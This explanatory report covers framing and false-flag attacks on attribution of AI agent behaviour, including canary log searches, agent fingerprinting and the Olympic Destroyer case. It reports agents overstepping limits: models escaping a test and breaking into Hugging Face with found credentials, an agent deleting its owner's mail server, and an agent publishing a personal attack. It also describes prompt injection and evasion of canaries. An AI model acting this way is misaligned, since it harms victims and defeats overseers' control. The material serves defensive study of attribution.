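# False-flag and framing attacks on systems that attribute AI agent behaviour

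## What is a framing attack on AI agent attribution?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send messages, browse websites or execute code as well as answer questions. When an agent causes harm, agent attribution is the process of linking its behaviour to a model, the company that hosts the model, a customer account or a person. In a framing attack, someone arranges the evidence so that investigators blame a particular party who was not responsible.

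Concern about planted evidence predates AI agents. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014), which proposed software to help analysts weigh conflicting clues, argued that cyber operations are hard to trace partly because adversaries can easily plant false clues. Agents add a new party, the company that hosts the model, and a new source of evidence, that company's logs.

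### Who sees what

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that ran on hosted models. Social media adverts invited Indonesian men to a dating club and linked to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot steered them to Telegram, where scammers used a mix of human and automated replies to press them for payments.

The chatbot is a simple agent. The scam network is its operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent. OpenAI is the vendor, which hosts the model and logs each call to it under an account, the vendor's record of a customer. This network had a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one account for the API, which lets programs call a model directly. A session is one logged run of calls under an account, such as a conversation with one target.

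The target sees a persona, a Telegram handle and demands for money. He cannot tell from the chat which company hosts the model, or even be certain that there is a model. The vendor sees the calls to the model, but not the agent's tools, the machine it runs on, or anything it does in the outside world. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap. The paper assumes that the vendor keeps the input, output, timestamp, session and account of each call for a limited time. OpenAI ran into this gap with the dating club. Its main evidence was what the scammers had typed in, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and takings of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those claims.

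Sometimes one company has evidence of the behaviour, another has evidence of its source, and the two are matched because one company contacts the other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a different Cambodian network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. In July 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and mapped the credentials it had touched. Yet in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a vendor-hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and had escaped from an internal test. Its security team had noticed the anomalous activity internally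 before the two companies' teams connected.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human intruders pose the same difficulty, and that platform records, payment trails and legal process are enough to solve individual cases. They are concerned about volume, because agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them. There is also no vendor log to consult if an operator runs a model on its own hardware.

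Routine attribution requires a marker, which is any trace that serves as evidence of origin, such as a distinctive string, a name in the record of a code change, a metadata field, or a watermark (a statistical pattern that some vendors put into their models' output). Chocron and colleagues propose that defenders plant markers where the agent will read them, so that the vendor can search its logs for them. Spoofing a marker means producing it without being the party it should identify. A framer can spoof a marker or cause a genuine one to appear in the wrong place. In either case, a vendor that searches its logs honestly may still identify the wrong party.

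### From the model to the motive

Attributing an AI agent's behaviour involves at least five separate findings: which model produced the behaviour, which vendor served the model, which account made the calls, who controlled the account, and what that person intended. Herbert Lin drew a similar distinction before AI agents existed. His *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates the machine, the human pressing the keys and the party ultimately responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for states that deploy autonomous cyber weapons, separating whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Both works hold that an answer at one level does not establish the answer at the next.

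Identifying the model behind an AI agent does not necessarily identify the vendor, because several companies may serve the same open-weight model. It does not identify the account either, because thousands of customers can share one model. Chocron and colleagues raise this objection to watermarks and fingerprints, the latter being incidental technical traits that tend to identify a piece of software or its maker. At best, both show which model wrote a text, and only the vendor's records connect a session to an account.

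Ordinary theft can mislead an investigator who has identified an account and is trying to identify the person behind the attack. Lin compares this to a case where John Doe's car kills a pedestrian while John Doe isn't driving. In his scenario, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from an 84-year-old woman's machine in Arkansas, but the intruder is in Greece. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that its models had found exposed credentials and used them to enter four accounts on four outside services, one of which became a relay for outgoing traffic. An investigator who traced the traffic only as far as that relay would have found a real customer who had no part in the attack.

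Correctly identifying who carried out an act may not settle who is responsible for it. In the WhatsApp case, OpenAI found signs of trafficking and forced labour among the scam workers, and warned that people who conduct scams can themselves be victims. At the state level, Malik and colleagues treat the origin of NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017, as resolved, based on reused code and overlapping infrastructure set out in a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, but who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented.

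Intent is the hardest level to establish, and agents make it harder. Lin gives the example of Susan, an office worker whose computer demonstrably deleted a colleague's spreadsheet. The network records are accurate, but someone may have tricked her into deleting it or logged in under her name. An agent can put its owner in the same position without the owner using the keyboard. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that encounters a hidden instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The session belongs to the operator's account, and a perfect log search would return it, but the attacker who wrote the instruction is the proximate cause. No human appears to have wanted the break-in at Hugging Face.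 By OpenAI's account, the models were trying to get the answers to a test.

### Evasion, accident, false flag and framing

An investigation can miss the culprit for quite different reasons, and most of them do not involve framing.

In evasion, the operator tries to leave no usable trail. The adversary in the study by Chocron and colleagues does only this. It rewrites, filters or drops incoming text so that the vendor's search finds no match, while keeping the agent good enough at its job. The study assumes that this adversary cannot make an honest vendor return a false match. Its results therefore bear on whether a guilty operator can escape identification, but not on whether the same operator could steer the search towards somebody else.

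Misattribution can happen without deception, because different intruders often use the same tools. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the example of RawDisk, a disk-wiping tool used in both the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, which analysts largely attribute to Iran, and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea. Anyone who treated the tool as one group's signature would have attributed both attacks to the same group. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that AI will make this problem worse, because attackers who share the same AI tools are harder to tell apart, and because humans leave fewer clues when AI performs more of the attack.

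A false flag is any operation that deliberately leaves evidence pointing to someone else. The term comes from naval warfare, where ships hoisted another nation's colours. Often the evidence only needs to point away from the attacker. After hackers knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015, a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, supposedly affiliated with ISIS, claimed responsibility. Investigators soon suspected hackers with links to Russian military intelligence. The disguise required little more than an online persona and a false statement, and it did not depend on any particular person being punished.

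People use the term "false flag" differently. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by The Cipher Brief, reserves it for impersonating a real actor rather than inventing an identity. He makes this distinction because a victim who retaliates will hit whoever the attacker impersonated.

In a framing attack, the attacker picks a party and succeeds only if the people or systems doing the attribution wrongly blame that party. This blame is the attacker's aim, or at least a necessary part of the plan. The target might be an account holder, a named developer, or a vendor whose watermark appears on text that its model never wrote. Framing is more demanding than diversion, which works if investigators simply fail to identify the attacker, because it needs them to reach one specific wrong answer and keep believing it.

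The difficulty of a framing attack depends on who investigates it. Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA division chief, told The Cipher Brief that cyber false flags generally do not fool intelligence services for long. Those services can check technical clues against intercepted communications and human sources. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists further clues that a forger of scripts does not control, such as motive, the trail of money or stolen data, and the ownership of the servers that command an attack. An AI vendor's abuse team may have little more than a complaint and its own logs. Governments' experience with false flags is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI company would detect a framing attack, and probably an overly optimistic one.

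### Who gains and who pays

A business rival could gain from a competitor's suspension, particularly if the competitor's product depends on one vendor's model. A harasser could copy a tactic already used on social media. The February report by OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described efforts to silence dissidents, including abusive reporting of their social media accounts and forging documents. Abusive reporting leads a platform to punish the target, and harassers could try the same tactic on a vendor that suspended accounts on thin evidence.

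An attacker who only wants to delay an investigation doesn't need to have anything against the party they frame. While investigators pursue the wrong account, the one actually responsible can keep running. Evidence may also be lost during the delay, because vendors probably keep detailed session logs for only a limited time. States can also benefit politically. According to The Cipher Brief, false flags serve mainly to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the will to respond.

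The holder of the framed account is harmed first. Chocron and colleagues expect a vendor to respond to a match with measures ranging from a warning, through throttling and suspension, to termination, and an authority with the right legal process could obtain the customer's details. Their protocol also keeps the attribution request confidential from the operator, which makes sense when the operator is a scammer who would otherwise escape. But an innocent operator, and any customers who rely on its agents, may first learn of the matter when the agents stop working. The original victim is also harmed, because the real attacker remains at large.

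### Two error rates

A test for a marker makes mistakes even when nobody is lying. In one experiment, Chocron and colleagues used synthetic chat conversations in which the marker was a secret combination of writing patterns worked into one side of the chat. At one setting, the test flagged 96.4% of the conversations that carried the marker (its true-positive rate) and 1.5% of those that did not (its false-positive rate).

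Suppose 1,001 sessions, each from a different account, are active when a scam message goes out, and one of them is the scammer's. The test will very probably flag that session, along with about 15 of the other 1,000. A vendor that suspended every flagged account would cut off about 15 innocent customers to stop one scammer, which is why Chocron and colleagues treat the output as a list of candidates for staff to review. A stricter setting lowered the detection rate to 79.0% and the false-positive rate to 0.20%. In the same example, it would flag about two innocent sessions but miss the scammer roughly one time in five.

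The researchers measured both false-positive rates on 180,000 conversations that nobody had tampered with. The rates therefore cover only matches that occurred by chance, and the test could flag innocent sessions more often if someone deliberately planted the marker in them.

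## How are an agent's actions linked to a vendor or an account?

Chocron and colleagues' protocol uses markers, which they call canaries, to connect an agent's visible behaviour to an account in a vendor's logs. A defender plants the canaries where an agent will read them.

### From a complaint to a list of sessions

The protocol needs an authority to act for the victim, such as a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. Suppose a platform's abuse team takes over the victim's side of a conversation with a scam agent. The team lists signals that would look ordinary there, such as giving over-precise figures or ending on a rhetorical question. It picks *k* of them at random, keeps the selection secret, and works them into the messages the agent will read.

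The team notes when the agent read the messages. Because it does not know which vendor hosts the model, it sends every participating vendor its secret selection, a narrow time window and a threshold, *m*. Each vendor checks every session active in the window and counts how many of the *k* signals appear in the text the model received. A session matches if it contains at least *m* of them. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 4, for example, a session can still match if one signal is lost before it reaches the model.

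The vendor ranks the matching sessions by score. It can look into the accounts itself or return the list to the authority for investigation or legal process. The vendor does all the searching, so the authority never sees the content of unrelated sessions, and ordinary customers do not have to register their agents in advance.

The time window keeps the search manageable because the work depends on how many sessions were running at that moment, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues found that a search for exact strings took time proportional to the number of sessions. Their largest trial had 13,000 sessions, but they expect vendors to handle millions at once.

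The authority can easily get a canary to an agent that answers messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next, perhaps to the next employee in a company directory, and leave canaries there that send an alert when read. Chocron and colleagues argue that a wrong prediction only causes the search to miss the agent, because an unread canary cannot produce a match. Their argument does not cover cases where a different agent reads the canary.

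### Exact strings and recognisable properties

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message or a long random identifier on a web page. The vendor only has to search its logs for it. One string is usually enough, because a long random identifier is very unlikely to occur twice. In the tests, this search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a web server's response to the hacking agent.

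But strings can disappear for innocent reasons. Speech recognition software may mishear a code read out over the phone, a browsing agent may strip a page down before passing it to the model, and a long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary. Chocron and colleagues put marked web pages through several common kinds of processing. Even when a language model extracted the page content, the eight most durable types of string each survived more than 60% of the time.

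A semantic canary is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, so it can survive rewording. The messaging tests used 30 conversational habits, including using Latin phrases and citing gut feelings as evidence. The web and hacking tests used 28 kinds of page content, such as a discussion forum, a casino promotion or a charity's appeal for donations. To detect these properties, the vendor needs a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether each one is present, because a text search cannot find them.

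None of these properties identifies anyone on its own, since plenty of innocent websites have forums, so Chocron and colleagues rely on the combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose five properties from 30, but coincidental matches are much more likely than this number implies if only three of the five have to match. They also tried to select properties of middling frequency, because a very rare property would look out of place and a very common one would do little to identify which session had received the canary.

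The vendor returns a list of candidates rather than a single culprit, because innocent sessions will contain some of the same combinations by chance and the classifier makes mistakes.

### What the tests measured

In the messaging test, Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, generated twelve-turn conversations covering 41 everyday scenarios. A language model then planted the canary by rewriting one of the human's messages for each signal. The detector looked for the signals in the internal activations of a model processing the conversation. A vendor can record these activations, but an outsider cannot.

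The web test represented an agent that scrapes pages for later misuse. The researchers added signals to 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the cyber test, they built an agent on Qwen 3.5-9B and had it try to break into 15 practice websites, each with a hidden string to recover. Each attempt at a website counted as one session.

The table shows one setting from each test, with five planted signals in every case.

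| Test | Signals needed for a match | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Unmarked sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 conversations |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 pages |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 sessions |

The detection rates are almost the same, but the false-positive rates differ sevenfold. Requiring all five signals in the web test reduced false positives to 2.0% and detection to 86.3%. Planting more signals helped in messaging, where a search requiring four out of nine found 99.4% of marked conversations. When the researchers searched for a different secret selection from the one they had planted, 1.9% of conversations still matched at a threshold of five out of nine. If several authorities are investigating at once, an agent that has read one authority's canary could therefore turn up in another's search.

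The cyber figures are the least certain. They rest on only 150 unmarked sessions, so five false matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 1.4% and 7.6%. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed. They also discarded any marked page on which the detector recognised none of the planted signals, which may have raised the detection rate slightly.

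The marked examples in the web and cyber tests were longer than the unmarked ones, and no comparison used examples of equal length. A longer text gives the detector more chances to find a property, so some of the apparent success may come from length rather than from the canary. For the same reason, a long innocent session might produce a false match more often than the shorter unmarked examples did.

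Some innocent sessions are probably more likely than others to be falsely matched. In the cyber test, the average unmarked session set off 6.3 of the 28 property detectors. If the detectors went off independently, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would match at least five of seven signals, but Chocron and colleagues measured 3.8% at that setting. The properties probably occur together, so that a few sessions with varied content account for a large share of the false matches.

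In other experiments, operators who tried to evade semantic canaries often reduced the detection rate, sometimes severely, but they generally also degraded their own agents' work.

All of these results come from synthetic conversations, archived pages and practice websites. A vendor's real traffic would include many customers running the same popular agent on similar material at the same time, so the false-positive rate there could be quite different.

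### What the protocol takes on trust

Chocron and colleagues assume that an operator trying to hide may know the full list of possible signals, how many were planted and the threshold, but not which ones were secretly selected. They also assume that the operator cannot alter the vendor's logs or see the authority's request.

The vendor must search faithfully and keep each session tied to the right account. The analysis excludes compromised or colluding vendors. Requests must come from authenticated parties with a legitimate reason to make them. The vendor limits how many requests each party can make and keeps a record for auditors.

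None of the paper's eight appendices deals with framing. One classifies malicious agents by whether they target computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources or other AI systems, but it doesn't list the attribution process as a target. Another calculates an operator's chance of avoiding a match, but not the chance of someone deliberately causing one. The paper comes closest to discussing framing in its ethics statement, which warns of "misuse and false attribution". It recommends that vendors review matches before acting and that thresholds reflect the consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't propose thresholds for particular penalties.

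A genuine match shows that text resembling the canary entered a session under a particular account at about the right time. To conclude that the account ran the harmful agent, an investigator also has to assume that only the harmful agent read the canary.

### Fingerprints identify software

A website's operator can observe how a visitor connects and behaves, but cannot search a vendor's logs. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether those observations are enough to tell agents apart. They built a website with seven pages of small tasks. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. On another, the hidden labels of a quiz's answer buttons contradicted the visible text.

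Six agent systems each visited the site 30 times with the same instructions. Three were the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the others were the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The researchers also recorded 30 human volunteers and three conventional web crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically. They trained a classifier on the timing of requests, the way the browser set up an encrypted connection, the descriptive headers sent with each request, and behaviour on the page.

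Behaviour alone identified the six agents and the humans with 100% accuracy, the same as all four kinds of evidence together. The agents' designs explain much of this accuracy. Skyvern filled in text boxes without producing any key presses. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which work from screenshots, moved the pointer and typed one character at a time. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button hidden until the pointer reached it.

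Connection traits were much less reliable, with an accuracy of 76.7% using the encryption setup and 82.0% using the headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical in these traits, and neither the encryption setup nor the headers alone correctly identified any Gemini visits. Some of these traits belong to the machine rather than the agent. For example, the order in which a browser lists its preferred encryption methods can depend on the computer's processor.

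A website that must decide quickly has to rely on these weaker traits, because an agent shows little behaviour in its first few requests. After three requests, the combined classifier scored just over 60% on F1, a measure lowered by both missed and mistaken identifications.

A perfect score over 30 visits does not rule out errors. A classifier that misidentified an agent one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of identifying it correctly on all 30 visits. The test also favoured the classifier because all the visits were to one website with one set of instructions. The researchers did not check whether a classifier trained on one version of an agent recognises the next. The volunteers used the research team's laptop, so their connection traits may partly describe that laptop. The classifier could only assign categories it had learned, so it would have given an unfamiliar agent the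 name of a familiar one. Kang and colleagues discuss how hard it would be for an agent to imitate a human visitor, but leave testing this to future work.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reached similar conclusions with more data. It compared seven browsing agents, each run 1,000 times, with 56 students. Behaviour again separated them almost perfectly, but the browser's technical characteristics did not. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all produced the same browser fingerprint. In the classifier's training data, that fingerprint came most often from Atlas, so the classifier labelled some visits by Anthropic's agent as visits by OpenAI's, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

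Wang and colleagues also found that behaviour can depend on the task. Claude normally filled in text boxes without pressing keys, but switched to key presses when the instructions asked for them. A fingerprint may therefore reflect the operator's instructions as well as the choice of agent.

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the software, not the customer using it. Kang and colleagues ran all three open-source frameworks on the same OpenAI model and could still tell them apart, so the fingerprint depended on the framework rather than the model. Anyone can download Browser Use and connect it to a model from one of several vendors, so a website operator who recognised it would not know which vendor to contact.

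Recognising a vendor's own product is more informative because it points to a company. But the fingerprint cannot identify an individual user, and Wang and colleagues put the paying user base of ChatGPT's agent at 50 million. An investigator could use the fingerprint to decide which vendor to ask first, or to question a canary match from a different vendor.

### Acting alone or on instructions

Once a vendor has found the right account, the account's operator may say that the agent acted on its own. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outside observer usually cannot check this. The study covers 370,737 posts from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026. The agents' owners configure them privately.

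Any post that an agent wrote on its own initiative could also have come from an operator privately telling the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time. An observer sees the text, timing, community, votes and replies, which could be identical in both cases. A better classifier would not help, because the evidence that distinguishes the two cases is in the private instructions.

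Zerhoudi and colleagues present this as a conjecture. They consider only the two extremes of full autonomy and human direction, although real instructions range from "be helpful" to the exact wording of a post. If an observer cannot tell the extremes apart, finer distinctions will be no easier.

If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted without one. A slow response doesn't show whether a person instructed the agent. Even a fast response may follow a standing order, such as an instruction to answer every criticism immediately. Speed is therefore better evidence that nobody approved the particular message than that nobody asked for messages of that kind.

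Under the conjecture, both explanations remain possible, but they need not be equally likely. An investigator may have good reasons to favour one, because posts sometimes reveal information about the operator. In a pattern search, 26.8% of the posts appeared to disclose credentials, locations or operators' identities. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat these disclosures as hints that a human may have been directing the agent, but the absence of a disclosure is not evidence either way.

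Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, is more optimistic about distinguishing an agent's own posts from those prompted by a human. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly and that human prompting would disrupt the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. He classified accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

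Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between. Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown of the platform, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, far more than their usual share. This supports a link between irregular posting and an attentive owner, but it does not show that the owner dictated any particular post.

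Li's method describes an account's habits over two weeks, but an investigation usually concerns one act. An operator can schedule instructions at regular intervals, as Li acknowledges, and an agent acting on its own may post irregularly because its hosting is unreliable. Li also cites reporting by the news site 404 Media that an exposed part of Moltbook's system let people post as any agent, so some posts may not have come from the named agent.

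Much can remain uncertain even after an operator comes forward. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer rejected the change, a long personal attack on him appeared on the agent's blog. According to the maintainer's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator contacted him anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator claimed to have sent the agent only brief messages such as "you respond, dont ask me".

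The maintainer, who was the victim of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. He thought autonomy was likely because the activity ran continuously for 59 hours, and research and writing appeared too quickly for a person working by hand. He remained uncertain because the operator was anonymous, had supplied no activity logs, and could have invented the account of events.

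The operator had also switched between models from several vendors, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A canary search would have found only the calls to the vendor whose model read the canary. That might be enough to identify an account, but not to reconstruct how the attack came about.

The operator would hold much of the missing evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for agents, examines a reputational attack of this kind and lists evidence that could matter, including the operator's prompts, configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts and records of switches between models. It distinguishes between the operator setting the broad goal, the agent turning criticism into a personal attack, and the publication of the attack without human review. Under this analysis, an operator can be liable without having ordered the attack, depending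 on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

A vendor is better placed than an outside observer because its logs include the text sent to the model, including any instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that access to an agent's configuration could partly solve the problem. But a configuration file does not necessarily show who wrote each line. The personality file of the agent MJ Rathbun included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. An investigator could not tell from the finished file alone whether the operator or the agent had written them.

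## What have false flags in cyber operations shown?

A finished file rarely shows who wrote each part of it. Investigators of state hacking faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and some attackers planted evidence to mislead them. One of the best-documented cases is the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The attackers copied a technical fingerprint from a North Korean group's malware so exactly that a security company's search returned a perfect match.

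### The attack on the Winter Games

On 9 February 2018, attackers ran a program that deleted files and stopped computers from restarting. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), the main wave came at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics, and the attack affected thousands of computers at the organising committee and at a company that provided IT support to the Games. Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network equipment maker Cisco, wrote that the Olympic website reportedly went offline, which stopped people printing their tickets, and that reporters at the venue lost their wireless connection.

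The malware, known as Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords from each computer it infected, added them to its own code and used them to reach the next computer. A component called the wiper then destroyed the files. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* lists victims beyond the Games' network, including the IT company Atos in France and two ski resort hotels. The Russian security company Kaspersky got access to an affected server at a hotel, so its researchers could study a victim's machine as well as copies of the malware.

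### Three countries under suspicion

Hackers reuse their own code, so analysts compare new malware with older samples. This method had already linked the WannaCry ransomware to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. Five days after the Olympic attack, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future reported that the same method was now pointing to several suspects at once (*Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, 2018).

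Some of Olympic Destroyer's code resembled Lazarus's. It looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and malware from the robbery of Bangladesh's central bank had used the name evtchk.bat. Both programs also erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, which Talos had seen in no other malware. But the security company BAE Systems had already published both details, so anyone could have imitated them, as Talos pointed out. Recorded Future found further overlaps with several Lazarus programs and called them trivial but consistent.

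The evidence for China came from Intezer, a company that specialises in detecting reused code. Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. This was weak evidence, because APT3 had built its tool from Mimikatz, a free program that anyone can download. The stronger evidence was that Olympic Destroyer generated encryption keys with a function that Intezer had only seen in malware from APT10, another Chinese group.

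Russia had an obvious motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred its athletes from competing under the Russian flag. Olympic Destroyer also resembled NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. Both spread through the same two Windows administration tools and passed stolen passwords to their main module in the same way. Olympic Destroyer also contained, but never used, four data structures from published code for EternalBlue, an exploit that NotPetya had used. Talos thought the malware's author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, though they could also have been left over from an abandoned feature.

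Recorded Future argued that the figures gave a false sense of precision. An analyst can measure exactly what percentage of two files is identical, but must judge what that percentage means. With a low enough threshold, an analyst could build a coherent case linking the same malware to North Korea, China or Russia.

Talos declined to name an attacker. Its analysts thought the evidence contradictory and suspected that the attacker had planted some of it. They expected any decisive evidence, such as intercepted communications or human sources, to belong to organisations with good reason to keep it secret. They also worried that a government that had carried out the attack could quote a researcher's wrong accusation in its own defence.

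### A parts list that did not fit

On 13 February, Kaspersky's researchers found a much closer match with Lazarus, which they later described on the company's research site, Securelist. The match was in the wiper's Rich header, a block of data near the start of most programs built with Microsoft's standard tools. The header records which tools, and which versions of them, produced the pieces of the program, and how many pieces came from each. Two programs with identical Rich headers were therefore probably built in the same environment.

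The wiper's header was identical to one in a file from BlueNoroff, the offshoot of Lazarus behind the Bangladesh robbery. In a statement reproduced by Security Affairs, Kaspersky reported a 100% match with known Lazarus components and no overlap with any other file it had examined, clean or malicious.

Anyone with the BlueNoroff file could copy its header. Yet a matching header was excellent evidence by the usual measure, because a marker that never appears in unrelated files has a false-positive rate close to zero.

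Kaspersky's researchers thought the match seemed too good to be true, so they held back from naming Lazarus and compared the header with the program itself. The header described a C++ program with three source files, built with Visual Studio 6, Microsoft's programming software from 1998, and some slightly newer Windows libraries. That was true of the BlueNoroff file. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with startup code found only in programs built with the 2010 version of Visual Studio.

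The researchers also reconstructed the wiper's source code, built it with Visual Studio 2010 and examined the resulting header. It listed 14 C++ components instead of three, 99 imported functions instead of 77, and nothing from Visual Studio 6. Microsoft's tools could not have produced the wiper and its header together, so Kaspersky concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from the BlueNoroff file.

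A second version of the wiper, olymp.exe, supported this conclusion. Someone in France uploaded it on the day of the attack to a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Unlike the version Kaspersky had already studied, it did not wait an hour before shutting a computer down, and its Rich header appeared genuine. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to add the false header.

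The file's timestamp gave its build time as 10:42 GMT, after the attack on the hotels at around 9:00. Timestamps are easy to alter, so this was weak evidence by itself. But 10:42 GMT is 7:42 p.m. in Korea, and the prosecutors later said that the attackers launched the wiper inside the IT company's network at that time. The match suggests that the timestamp was real and that the attackers were still building new versions during the attack.

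Kaspersky had established that the fingerprint was false. Its researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters, in a story carried by SBS, that he was certain the attackers had inserted it to implicate Lazarus but did not know who they were. In principle, Lazarus could have planted a clumsy copy of its own fingerprint to look like the victim of a frame-up. Nothing in the header could rule this out, so investigators needed evidence from outside the malware.

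### What the governments published

That evidence became public in October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, when a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The officers belonged to Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. Prosecutors alleged that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, had developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that members of the conspiracy had spent the months before the attack analysing Lazarus's malware to imitate it.

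The indictment also describes activity outside the malware. On 6 and 8 February 2018, an officer created email accounts in the name of the chief executive of a company that supplied timekeeping devices to the Games, and used one to send deceptive emails to the Games' official timekeepers. The prosecutors say he set up the accounts through infrastructure also used in the Olympic Destroyer attack. At 2:23 p.m. Moscow time on 9 February, about 40 minutes after the wiper launched in the IT company's network, the conspirators logged in to a server in Moscow and looked for news about one of the timekeeping companies.

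These details are far more specific than a resemblance between two programs, and they concern records that would be hard for a malware forger to fake. But the prosecutors did not publish the records or explain how they knew what the officers had been studying. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020), the Justice Department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments for their help but did not specify what each had contributed. It also noted that the charges were only accusations and that the defendants were presumed innocent.

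The prosecutors present the campaign as a response to the Olympic committee's decision of 5 December 2017 to suspend Russia, but they date the first preparations for the deceptive emails to early November and for the malware attack to 4 December, both before the decision. Russia may well have expected the suspension, since investigations into its doping programme had been running for years.

Britain named the same unit on the day the US announced its charges. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the government said that the GRU had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the unit was "almost certainly" responsible, which it defined as a probability of at least 95%. The announcement contained almost no technical evidence. The American indictment mentions imitation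 of Lazarus but not of any Chinese group, so it is unclear from the public record whether the GRU planted the similarities to Chinese hackers or simply used some of the same tools. Moscow has repeatedly denied the hacking allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

If the governments are right, some of the early evidence pointed to the correct culprit. Prosecutors accuse Andrienko and Pliskin of working on NotPetya as well, which would explain the similarities that Talos noticed. SecurityWeek reported in 2018 that Kaspersky had also found signs of another Russian group, Sofacy. Sofacy and Sandworm are separate groups within the GRU, according to later research by the security company Mandiant. But in February 2018, nobody looking at the malware alone could reliably tell these genuine clues from the planted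 ones. The planted clues did not convince careful analysts that Lazarus was responsible, but they made the genuine evidence much less useful.

### Other false flags

In *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), Brian Bartholomew and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then at Kaspersky, described earlier cases of attackers planting clues for researchers to find. They asked readers to treat the paper's national attributions as industry rumour, and they withheld some of the supporting evidence for legal and commercial reasons. Three of the five cases below come from their paper.

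| Operation | Apparent culprit | What exposed the deception | How sure the finding is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turla's retreat from a European victim, 2012 | Chinese hackers | Not published | Depends on the researchers' word |
| TigerMilk attacks on Peru, 2015 | The makers of Stuxnet | An expired certificate with no practical use | Strong evidence of a decoy, but the attacker is unknown |
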